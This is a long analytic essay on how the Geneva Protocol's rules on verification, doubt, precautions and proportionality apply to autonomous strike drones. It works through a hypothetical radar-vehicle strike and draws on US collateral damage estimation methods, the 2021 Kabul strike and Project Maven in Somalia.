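Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC adds that an army can't use its choice of an autonomous weapon as an excuse for skipping checks that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a reconnaissance drone could photograph the yard again just before launch, the commander has to consider sending it. If a drone with a working link is available, the commander can't choose one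 without a link and then argue that the drone couldn't report back. Good recognition software does not satisfy the duty on its own.

Some doubt will usually remain after these checks. Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, a person who may or may not be a civilian "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

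The drone cannot be sure whether the object in the yard is a radar vehicle or a lorry. Article 52(3) refers to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, which a radar vehicle does not. But Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, consider it self-evident that doubt can also bar attacks on objects outside the article's wording. In one of their examples, which is very close to this case, an attacker sees a vehicle through an infrared sensor and has to decide whether it is military or civilian.

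Neither article specifies how much doubt rules out an attack. The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s rejected proposals to define when the presumption about people would end. Read literally, the articles would forbid an attack if there were any doubt. Schmitt and Schauss reject this reading because armies have always attacked some targets without being certain.

They describe several attempts to draw the line:

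- The British military manual gives a person the benefit only of "substantial doubt", and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.
- A manual on air and missile warfare, written by a group of experts, asks whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same position hold back.
- Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, borrows from US law on police searches. He would require only reasonable suspicion for obvious military equipment, probable cause for objects that are normally civilian, and a preponderance of evidence for civilians who appear to be taking part in the fighting.
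- Adil Haque, another law professor, would require evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence for protected status, and is reliable enough to justify a belief at all. His test concerns attacks on people.

The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's law of war manual, since replaced, denied that the two presumptions were customary law, but even it ruled out attacks on hypothetical or speculative grounds.

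Under most of these tests, an attacker may act with more doubt when its own soldiers are in danger. A patrol that sees a man raise something to his shoulder may have a second to decide. An autonomous strike drone has no crew, so this reason for accepting doubt is much weaker, though it still applies if the radar is helping to shoot down the army's aircraft.

With an autonomous drone, someone has to take a side in this old disagreement by setting a numerical confidence threshold. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, cite an earlier UN study which found that many disputes over how the law applies to autonomous weapons began as disputes about the law itself, and that these weapons amplify them. The threshold is a good example, because a planner who thinks only substantial doubt matters could set it lower than one who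 wants the evidence to be clearly on one side, and both could say they were following the Protocol.

Schmitt and Schauss object to any fixed threshold because they think the acceptable level of doubt depends on the situation. They express their own approach in formulas but warn against using these to make targeting decisions mechanically. A drone without a link has to decide almost mechanically. Its planners could give it a higher threshold for a village than for a desert, but it cannot respond to a circumstance that nobody foresaw.

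### What changes when the search widens

Suppose the yard is empty when the drone arrives, but the drone has fuel left. The obvious response is to search nearby, because the vehicle may only have moved to another part of the village.

Assume that the software flags 95% of real radar vehicles and 1% of other vehicles. These figures are invented, and the error rate is ten times the one assumed earlier for the search over farmland, to allow for a more confusing scene. The village contains 50 other vehicles. If the radar vehicle is certainly among them, the expected number of correct flags is 0.95 and the expected number of wrong ones is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so 0.5 ÷ 1.45, or roughly a third, of the flags are wrong. If there is only an even chance that the radar vehicle is still in the village, the expected number of correct flags falls to 0.475 while the number of wrong ones stays the same, so about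 half the flags are wrong.

| Where the drone searches | Chance that the radar vehicle is there | Expected correct flags | Expected wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The yard, with one tractor in it | 80% | 0.76 | 0.01 | 1% |
| The village, with 50 other vehicles | 100% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 34% |
| The village, with 50 other vehicles | 50% | 0.475 | 0.50 | 51% |
| The village, with 50 other vehicles | 10% | 0.095 | 0.50 | 84% |

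The software is equally accurate in every row, but its matches become less reliable down the table because the drone examines more civilian vehicles and the target vehicle is less likely to be among them. The lower rows are also more realistic, because an empty yard is evidence that the vehicle has left, perhaps for somewhere far outside the village.

A drone with one warhead attacks the first vehicle it flags. If it comes across the vehicles in random order and the radar has an even chance of being in the village, the drone hits the radar on about 37% of missions and the wrong vehicle on about 31%. On the remaining 32%, it finds nothing to attack.

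Raising the threshold for flagging a vehicle reduces the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose the army raises it until the software flags only 80% of real radar vehicles and 0.1% of others. If there is an even chance that the radar is in the village, the share of flags that are wrong falls from 51% to 11%, but the drone misses one real radar vehicle in five instead of one in twenty. If the chance is only 10%, more than a third of flags are still wrong at the higher threshold.

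A second look from another angle also helps, but less than it would if the two looks were independent. Independent looks would cut a 1% error rate to 0.01%, but the lorry with the folded crane looks like a radar vehicle because of its shape, and it may well still look like one from the other side.

The wider search is also hard to defend legally. When half the flags are wrong, a flagged vehicle is no more likely to be a radar than not, and it would be odd not to call that substantial doubt. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates the weapon where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" it. The software has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one of the village's 50 civilian vehicles, so a commander who knew the figures could hardly call a strike on one of them unexpected. The ICRC also considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon without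 knowing which objects could set it off, so a commander who didn't know the figures would be no better off.

These objections are weaker for the search of the yard. A 1% chance that a flag is wrong leaves some doubt, but it could be low enough for a lawful attack under any of the tests above, provided the commander has also dealt with the danger to the house.

### Options when nothing matches

A drone that has neither found a target nor begun its dive usually has minutes to act, while one that breaks off in the final seconds has far fewer choices. People can decide before launch which of the following the drone should do. Several of the examples are missiles or have human operators, so they show that a response is technically possible but not that a drone could carry it out safely on its own.

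| Response | Main risk to civilians | Weapon that works in a similar way |
|---|---|---|
| Wait over the area | People arrive after the last human look at the target | Harpy, which circles until it detects a hostile radar |
| Widen the search | More wrong matches, beside buildings that nobody has assessed | No clear example; LOCAAS could search up to 86 km², but as part of its original task |
| Attack a second target that people approved before launch | The assessment of the second target is out of date | Cruise missiles that carry a small set of alternate targets |
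| Ask a person | The person sees only a poor picture, or has too little time | Delilah, an Israeli missile that circles while an officer looks for the target |
| Return | The drone crashes or explodes on the way back or on landing | Rotem L, a small Israeli quadcopter that its operator can recall |
| End the flight in a place chosen to avoid harm | Somebody is there after all | Storm Shadow, a Franco-British cruise missile that can fly to a crash point |

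Waiting makes sense for the Harpy because a radar has to transmit to be useful, and its transmissions reveal where it is. When a drone finds an empty yard, nothing suggests that the vehicle will come back. The wait could also be long, since a newer version of the Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours, enough time for people in a village to wake up, go to work and come home. Waiting a minute or two within the original time limit adds little risk and may be enough for a cloud of smoke to clear.

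LOCAAS is an imperfect precedent for widening the search. It could search an area of 86 km² in a flight of about 30 minutes and choose the highest-priority target, but its users would have approved that whole area before launch. A drone that leaves the 200 m circle because the yard is empty enters streets that the commander may have excluded on purpose.

A second approved target avoids this problem if people have assessed it as carefully as the first. TWZ describes alternate targets as an established feature of image-matching cruise missiles, and expects long-range drones to divert to a fixed second target in the same way. Suppose the reconnaissance crew saw another radar vehicle at the same time as the first, in a quarry 6 km from the village. The drone could reach it in 200 seconds, when the sighting would be about 29 minutes old. But Article 57(3) of the Protocol requires an attacker who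 can choose between targets with a similar military advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. If the two radars are equally important, the drone should have gone to the quarry first, with the radar beside the house as the reserve at most.

Asking a person is usually the best response when the link works. The Delilah missile was built around this. It can circle and send back pictures, and an officer, usually in the launch aircraft, identifies the target. The officer may know that the radar has moved or that the lorry belongs to a farm. If the link is jammed, the drone could circle until the signal returns or fly back to where it last had one. If that point is 3 km from the yard, the round trip takes 200 seconds, and the officer's approval would be less than two minutes old when the drone got back.

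Returning is risky because the armed drone must fly back over the same villages and land near the army's own soldiers. It must also keep enough fuel for the journey home, so it can't go as far or search as long. The Rotem L is relatively easy to bring back because it weighs only 6.5 kg, carries two grenades and flies at most about 10 km. Its operator calls it back by radio. A jammed drone would have to determine without its operator that its task was over and find its own way home.

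The Storm Shadow missile is the best precedent for ending a flight without an attack because the standard version, like a jammed drone, cannot receive orders to change course or destroy itself after launch. Near the target, it climbs, takes an infrared picture and compares it with a stored image. If it cannot find the target and the risk of harming civilians is high, it can fly to a crash point instead of attacking. The planners presumably judge that risk before launch, since they cannot send the missile new instructions afterwards.

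The crash point still has to be empty, because Storm Shadow carries a 450 kg warhead, about 14 times the weight of the Harpy's. A missile that fails will not always come down where its planners wanted. Janes, a defence publication, reported in March 2021 that a Storm Shadow or its French twin, SCALP, appeared to have missed its target in northern Iraq, after an Iraqi website published photographs of wreckage south of Mosul. Nothing in the report suggests a planned crash, so the case is little evidence of how well crash points work, but it shows why planners also need to consider the ground along the route.

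Armies have their own reason to dislike this option, because a drone that crashes without exploding gives the enemy its sensors and software. After a largely intact Storm Shadow missile came down in the Zaporizhzhia region in July 2023, the Russian news agency TASS claimed that Russian forces had recovered it for study. A drone can avoid this by blowing itself up over open ground. For autonomous weapons that users cannot switch off remotely, the ICRC says that self-destruction or self-neutralisation is necessary, with a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. States agreed to a similar rule in 1907, when they required certain naval mines to become harmless once the navy that laid them had lost control.

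For the jammed drone in the radar case, the safest rule is to search the circle until the time limit expires and then end the flight over a field that people chose before launch. The danger of ending the flight there does not depend on whether the software can tell a radar vehicle from a farm lorry. Reasonable exceptions would be striking a second target that was recently assessed, or flying back if the drone is designed to return. Widening the search is the worst of the six options, because it gives the software more chances to make a mistake in places where nobody has considered the consequences.

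### Whether a drone may choose its own substitute

The commander might object that sending the drone into a field wastes it when another radar could be working a kilometre away. If the drone recognises an enemy radar, and an enemy radar is a lawful target, not striking it may seem perverse.

Whether this counts as substitution depends on what people approved. The users of a Harpy approve attacks on every hostile radar of certain types within an area, so if the first radar it detects goes silent and it attacks the second, its task has not changed. The commander in the radar case approved a strike on one vehicle in one yard. If the vehicle has moved 150 m to a neighbour's barn, it is still the same military objective and still inside the circle. Whether the drone may follow it depends on what the commander assessed. If the crew looked at every building in the circle and the commander accepted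 a strike anywhere inside it, the drone is still carrying out that decision. If the commander considered only the house beside the yard, the decision does not cover a strike at the barn, because nobody has yet checked who lives next to it.

A missile launcher in the yard, where the radar used to be, is a harder case. It is military by nature, it stands where the commander expected a strike, and destroying it might be worth more than destroying the radar. An officer with a link to the drone might well approve the attack. But the commander judged the danger to the house on the assumption that the drone would hit a radar. A launcher may have missiles on board, and if they explode, they could kill people 40 m away who would have survived the planned strike. Recognising the launcher correctly would not give the drone a basis for deciding that the attack was lawful. A commander who wants the drone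 to attack launchers too should add them to the target profile, and assess the larger explosion, before launching the drone.

The ICRC points out that the military advantage of destroying identical objects may also change as the wider military situation develops. A radar that protects an enemy headquarters, for example, may protect nothing once the headquarters has moved. A drone that picks a substitute radar therefore has to determine what that radar contributes, whether attacking another target would serve the same purpose with less danger to civilians, and whether the likely harm to civilians is acceptable.

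Some military lawyers reply that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not require a human to perform it. They see no legal reason to forbid a machine from choosing a substitute target if it could one day do the analysis as well as a commander. The ICRC disagrees, because it reserves that judgement for people, however good the software becomes.

For a drone without a link, the two views lead to much the same answer. Until it can get the information that good judgement requires, it should attack only targets that people approved before launch, within the area they assessed. Much of that information is at headquarters and cannot reach the drone in flight. A ceasefire may start at noon, a convoy of refugees may have been told to shelter in the barn, or the drone's own side may have captured the second radar an hour ago and put a crew inside. The proposed Geneva rule against a system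 changing its own mission supports the same restriction.

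## Estimating how many civilians are near the target

Even if the vehicle in the yard is certainly the enemy radar, the commander still needs to know who else the explosion might kill. A collateral damage estimate forecasts how many civilians a strike will kill or injure and what civilian property it will damage. The estimate combines data from cameras and other sensors with assumptions about people no sensor can see, such as a family indoors or a farm worker under a tree. Once the drone has no radio link, only its own sensors can add new information to the forecast.

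### What sensors miss

The drone in the radar case can recognise a person from 200 m, but even a good camera shows little detail at that distance. With a 60-degree field of view, it covers a scene about 230 m wide. If the image is 1,920 pixels across, each pixel covers 12 cm, so a standing adult seen from the side is about 14 pixels tall and a small child about eight. From directly above, either covers only a few pixels. Heat cameras usually have fewer pixels. With 640 across the same scene, the adult is less than five pixels tall. The picture improves as the drone gets closer, but the drone has one second less to turn away for every 30 m it flies.

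Neither visible-light nor heat cameras can see through a roof. Heat cameras also can't see through ordinary window glass, and on a hot afternoon a person may be about as warm as the ground and so hard to pick out. Leaves and parked vehicles hide people too, and the software may miss someone sitting against a wall if it has learned to look for an upright outline.

The software also makes mistakes. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people and vehicles in drone footage, sent its first models to war zones in December 2017. In new terrain and uncertain conditions, they detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) takes these figures from an article in The Intercept, which cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Image recognition has improved greatly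 since then, so the figures are a poor guide to what a drone can detect today, though better software still won't let a camera see through a roof.

Planners have to estimate how many people are out of sight from what they know about the place. They may watch a house for days to learn when its occupants come and go, which the US military calls "pattern of life" analysis. If they don't have time for that, they use an average number of occupants for that kind of building. These averages can be badly out of date. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, told Defense Daily in 2021 that he and his colleagues had used historical census figures, which he was sure were very old. He was then working with an American university on better sources, such as mobile phone data showing when people are in an area. Such data can reveal people indoors but would miss most small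 children.

### The chance that someone is there

The general formula for expected deaths is a sum over everyone who may be near the target:

expected deaths = p₁k₁ + p₂k₂ + p₃k₃ + …

Here p is the chance that a particular person is present, and k is the chance that the strike kills that person if present.

In the radar case, suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that one person is near the yard and a 60% chance that the strike would kill that person if present. Four people live in the house 40 m away. Each is at home half the time, and the walls reduce the chance of death for anyone inside to 5%. The person near the yard adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to the expected deaths, and the family adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. The total is 0.28, or an average of 28 deaths per 100 such attacks.

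The drone then arrives and its sensor detects no one near the yard. This lowers the 30% chance that someone is there, but not to zero. Suppose that when someone is there, the sensor detects them 80% of the time, and that it never reports a person when no one is there. In 100 such attacks, someone is near the yard in 30. The sensor detects someone in 24 of these and misses them in six. It also detects no one in the 70 attacks where no one is there, which makes 76 attacks with no detection. Someone is present in six of those 76, so the remaining chance is 6/76, or about 8%.

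The result depends heavily on how well the person is hidden.

| Where the person would be | Chance that the sensor notices the person | Chance that someone is there after the sensor sees no one |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 95% | 2% |
| Partly hidden | 80% | 8% |
| Under trees | 40% | 20% |
| Indoors | 0% | 30% |

The starting chance in each row is 30%, and the sensor's success rates are again invented. In the bottom row, looking doesn't change the estimate. The result also depends on the starting chance. If there were a 60% chance of someone near the yard, perhaps because it is harvest time, an empty picture from the 80% sensor would leave a 23% chance.

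A second look would reduce the 8% to less than 2% if the two looks were independent, but, as with mistaken matches, they may not be. Suppose the sensor detects everyone in the open and no one under a shed roof, and a fifth of the people who come to the yard are under that roof. It would still detect 80% of people overall, but a second look would miss the same people as the first, so the chance would stay at 8% however long the drone circled.

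With an 8% chance of someone near the yard, expected deaths there fall from 0.18 to about 0.05. Expected deaths among the family stay at 0.10 because the camera cannot see into the house. The total is now about 0.15, two thirds of it from the house. A drone that aborts whenever it sees a person would reduce only the third that comes from the yard.

An average can also hide how bad the worst outcome would be. Suppose the family is always at home together or out together, and the blast either kills all four by bringing down the roof or harms none of them. The expected number of deaths from the house is still 0.10, but there is now a one in 40 chance that the whole family dies. A commander may reasonably want to know that chance as well as the average.

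### The American method

The US armed forces set out their own method in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). An earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *No-Strike and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), became public in 2011. The edition that replaced the 2015 one is classified, so current practice may differ. The method poses five questions:

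1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as chemical stores within the weapon's reach?
3. Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

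An analyst answers the middle questions by drawing a hazard area around the target. The radius depends on the weapon and allows for error in the weapon's aim and in the target's position. If nothing civilian is inside the area, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analyst usually moves to the next level, where the weapon is more specific and the area is generally smaller.

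| Level | What the analyst checks | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether anything civilian lies within one very large radius that covers almost every conventional weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The same for precision-guided weapons | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | The same for a particular warhead | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | Whether the blast would damage nearby buildings, given how they are built | That warhead, with tighter restrictions on its use |
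| 5 | How many civilian casualties to expect | An attack if the number is within the cut-off value |

Civilians can be in danger even when the estimate is low. At the first three levels, the radius ends where a standing, unprotected person has a less than 10% chance of a serious wound. Four people just outside it could each face nearly that risk, and the analyst would have no reason to count them. At the fourth level, the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors, where walls give some protection from fragments, and assesses damage to the building instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that nobody has properly measured the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although it has proved a significant danger in practice.

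Only the fifth level produces a number of people. For each building or outdoor site, the analyst calculates:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

Population density comes from a regional table with separate values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for buildings that the inner half of the radius reaches, and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half reaches. This is a coarse version of the general formula. It uses area and density instead of each person's chance of being present, and the casualty factor instead of their chance of being harmed. "Casualties" normally include the wounded, so the result covers injuries as well as deaths.

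Suppose the house beside the yard has 1,200 square feet of floor, all in the outer half of the radius. If the table gives three people per 1,000 square feet by day and five by night, the estimate is 1.2 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.9 by day and 1.2 × 5 × 0.25 = 1.5 by night. The analyst rounds up, to one casualty by day and two by night. If the cut-off value is one, the target counts as low risk, but with the restriction "Day attack only".

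Several rules make the method cautious about buildings. Analysts may ignore a small structure only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen. If they don't know who is in a tent, they use the density for a poor village house. If the target also serves civilians, they count everyone in the affected part as a civilian casualty unless intelligence shows otherwise. They must warn the commander if they have no imagery less than 90 days old.

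The method is much weaker for people who move, because it leaves out passing cars, pedestrians and anyone else whose presence the analyst cannot predict with reasonable certainty. It also does not account for weapon malfunctions or for secondary explosions, such as when a strike sets off stored ammunition or a vehicle's fuel. In the radar case, the estimate of one casualty covers only the house. It does not include a child who crosses the yard on the way home, unless someone has watched the yard long enough to expect the child.

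A pilot or an observer on the ground can partly make up for this by looking again just before the attack. The instruction allows them to make a quick estimate in the field, though it describes this as a degraded version that increases risk. A drone without a link would have to make the estimate alone, from a few seconds of video and with no information about the village.

For a moving target, the analyst can draw the radius around each civilian building along its possible route instead of around the target. A strike anywhere in these zones would count as high risk at that level. People could prepare the same map for an autonomous strike drone and forbid it to attack inside the zones, so it would not have to judge how dangerous a strike beside each house would be. If the radius for its warhead were 60 m, the yard would lie inside a zone, and the drone would have to wait for the vehicle to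 leave. Preparing the map would be practical for the 200 m circle but would take an enormous amount of work for 900 km² of villages.

### The casualty cut-off value

The casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher commander. Under the 2015 instruction, the defence secretary or the president had to approve any strike that exceeded it, unless they had delegated the decision. The cut-off determines who must approve a strike, not whether the expected deaths would be excessive in law.

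Defense Daily traces the idea to 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan. A Predator drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into his car, but a military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because four people around him might be civilians. Peter Gersten, an Air Force officer who was present, insisted that they were bodyguards. Omar escaped. Several months later, according to Gersten, US Central Command held a conference to agree on limits for expected civilian deaths in advance, so that commanders could act without such arguments. The limit was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. During much of Barack Obama's presidency it was zero for most targets, until the rules were relaxed at the end of 2016.

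In practice the limit could be flexible. Gersten, who later helped run the air war against Islamic State, recalled waking General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a value of 15, and said Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. If Gersten remembers correctly, he had to phone Austin in those cases, but the limit did little else to restrict him.

The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman said it had been neither effective nor useful. One critic, the retired general David Deptula, argued that a cut-off of zero went far beyond what the law required and prolonged the war, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, then director of the British monitoring group Airwars, thought there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to less civilian harm, because they showed commanders what their superiors would tolerate. Both could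 be right, since a low cut-off may spare people near the targets while leaving others under Islamic State for longer.

A cut-off value is easy to apply to an autonomous strike drone before launch, because the commander can still call a superior. It is much less useful after launch. Software could compare the number of people in the picture with a stored cut-off, but that number is only the visible part of the estimate and would leave out a family inside a house.

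### Predicted and recorded deaths

The obvious test of a collateral damage estimate is to compare it with the number of people who actually died. Garlasco told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years working on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon do this. He said it had stopped investigating on the ground in Afghanistan in 2015, so nobody compared expected and actual deaths. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff in 2010, said predicted and actual outcomes did differ and the Pentagon needed statistics to calibrate its tools. The Pentagon replied that it routinely updated its method with data from weapons and strikes. It considered statistics on a single tool generally impractical, because the enemy's conduct and many other factors also affect how many civilians die.

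The Pentagon has a point about the difficulty of measuring how many lives a tool saves, since nobody knows how many people would have died without it. But Lewis and Garlasco were asking for a simpler comparison of predicted and actual deaths. If analysts predict one death in each of 100 strikes, the actual total should be about 100, whatever the causes. If 300 people die, the estimates are too low, even if nobody can say exactly why.

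A strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how large the error can be. American aircraft dropped a bomb of about 250 kg on two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for the previous two days. The general who approved the strike didn't know that the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. The American method leaves out secondary explosions and cannot count people indoors whom nobody knows about, so it could not have predicted these deaths.

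The larger record supports the same conclusion, but it can't provide an error rate because it covers only suspected failures. *The New York Times* obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon reports on alleged civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths* recounts that the newspaper blamed flawed intelligence and rushed targeting for thousands of deaths, and found hundreds more that the documents had not counted. The uncounted deaths are a more basic problem, because a military that undercounts the dead will think its estimates are better than they are.

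Counts of civilian deaths can also arrive too late to correct the next estimate. In August 2026 the United States accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The Pentagon's official report (Department of War, 2026) also updated its information on operations in 2018. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the British defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it plans to automate more of its targeting.

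### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

According to the 2015 instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. That was the central error in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation, when a US drone crew and its commanders were looking for a bomber who might attack the airport. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* describes how a team in Qatar wrongly identified Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, as a threat and followed his car around the city. The missile killed him and others nearby. General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, later accepted that as many as ten civilians had died, up to seven of them children (Seyler and Martinez, 2021, *US general admits drone strike near Afghan airport that killed 10*).

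The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found that video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. The team had not noticed the child. If they had, they would probably at least have considered checking the target more thoroughly. Said thought that people who weren't looking for a child might well have missed this one, and called the evidence "100 per cent not obvious", the NZ Herald reported. KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that Said found errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, but no violation of the law.

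A better collateral damage estimate could not have corrected the main mistake, because it would have counted Ahmadi as the target, but it might still have saved the others. The team missed the child, who was visible in the video, and software can help with that. A program that searches every frame for people keeps searching even after the team believes it has found a bomber. It could have drawn a box around the child and left the team two minutes to think. This is a good argument for giving people such software, but a weaker one for a drone that attacks alone, because Ahmadi's car was an ordinary car and somebody had to work out from his behaviour that he was not a bomber.

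The aftermath also illustrates why casualty records are unreliable. On the day of the strike, a military spokesman said there were no indications of civilian casualties at that time. Analysts believed within three hours of the strike that three children had died, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

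### AI-assisted targeting in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of what happened to civilians after the United States began using AI to help find targets. It examines Project Maven, which reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017. Information about which strikes used Maven is classified, so the investigation could not compare those strikes with others. Instead, it compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after.

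| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The counts of strikes and deaths come from Airwars' records, as reported in Bot Mutiny. Deaths more than tripled, but the larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The increase in harm per strike is less certain. It went from one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, to one in five of 153, or about 31, and with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance.

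Other things also changed around the time Maven arrived. Shortly before, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Maven was partly meant to find more targets faster, so it may have contributed to the increase in strikes, but the data cannot separate its effect from the others, as the investigation acknowledges. The investigation concludes only that there is no evidence that the AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and its figures support that.

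The published account includes no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir, which replaced Google as Maven's technology partner after Google withdrew in 2018, said the system was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but did not explain the Somali figures. The official count at the time was very different from Airwars'. The Intercept (2020) reported that in February 2020 the US command for Africa still maintained that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, although its internal documents listed allegations of at least 18 dead or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone. The two were a woman and a child killed by a drone strike in April 2018. A Pentagon investigation found that the strike had followed standard procedures, according to a story carried by the Pulitzer Center (2023).

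People chose the targets and decided to fire in these strikes, and Maven at most helped them find and follow what they attacked. The rate of 0.52 deaths per strike therefore can't serve as a forecast for autonomous strike drones, whose rate might be higher or lower. Total deaths would still depend on the number of strikes, though. If cheap drones let an army attack twice as often, the average strike would have to kill half as many civilians to keep the total the same.

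In another case from the investigation, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the October 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said the men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. His two friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road but could not identify who was in it.

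## Deciding whether the expected civilian harm is excessive

If the drone reaches the yard and its sensor detects nobody, the expected number of civilian deaths is still about 0.15, mostly in the house. A better estimate might change that figure, but the commander would still have to decide whether destroying a radar is worth the risk. The rule of proportionality governs that decision but contains no numbers, so anyone who programs a drone to apply it has to supply them.

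### The proportionality rule

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage that the attacker expects. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires people who plan or decide on an attack to refrain from launching one that fails the same test.

Both articles concern what the attacker could expect beforehand. If a commander checks the yard properly and a child then runs into it unseen, the attack may be lawful even though the child dies. An attack that the commander expects to kill ten civilians for a trivial gain is unlawful, even if by luck nobody is hurt.

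The proportionality rule covers only harm that is incidental to an attack on a military objective, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains. Deliberately attacking the farmer's lorry would instead violate distinction, however few people it hurt. Even when the expected harm is not excessive, the attacker must also take feasible precautions. If the family will leave in ten minutes and waiting has no disadvantage, the commander has to wait.

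In this comparison, the ICRC counts indirect civilian harm, however distant or delayed, if the attacker could reasonably foresee it. If the yard also contained the transformer that supplies the village clinic, the deaths of patients when the power failed would count, even though no camera on the drone could show that the strike caused them.

### Why the advantage depends on the wider operation

The military advantage must be "concrete and direct", which excludes speculative gains. According to the ICRC, it must be substantial and relatively close. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol accepted only ground gained and the weakening of enemy forces, but the Pentagon's 2016 law of war manual also counted diverting the enemy's resources and attention. Under the manual, a commander could count the expected withdrawal of enemy air defences from the front to protect the enemy's remaining radars.

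States also disagree about how much of an operation to consider at once. Britain, France, Germany and seven other countries have declared that the advantage must be judged for an attack "as a whole", and the United States takes the same view. The ICRC accepts this for coordinated strikes but insists that such an attack have defined limits. In one of its examples, which is very close to the radar case, an army that launches autonomous loitering weapons at several radars as part of one attack on an air-defence system may consider what each strike contributes to the whole. Without such a connection, each strike has to be justified separately.

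Suppose four radars cover a valley, and aircraft can pass safely only if all four are gone. Destroying one radar achieves very little unless the other three are destroyed too. If two of the drones sent to the other radars crash on the way, the strike on the radar in the yard loses most of its value, but the drone approaching the yard has no way to detect this.

### The reasonable commander

Noll (2013) argues in *Analogy at War* that proportionality presupposes some third element to which both civilian losses and military advantage can be related. The law provides no common unit for the two, such as money or points. The legal test is instead how a reasonable person in the attacker's position would have judged them.

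The phrase "reasonable military commander" comes largely from a committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. In its 2000 report, the committee wrote that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. It added that commanders with different training and national histories would not always agree in close cases. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties.

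This standard leaves room for honest disagreement, but it requires a person whose information and reasoning a court can examine. If the drone is jammed, that person is the commander at launch, because nobody judges the attack after that point. A court can therefore ask only whether the commander reasonably foresaw what the drone might find.

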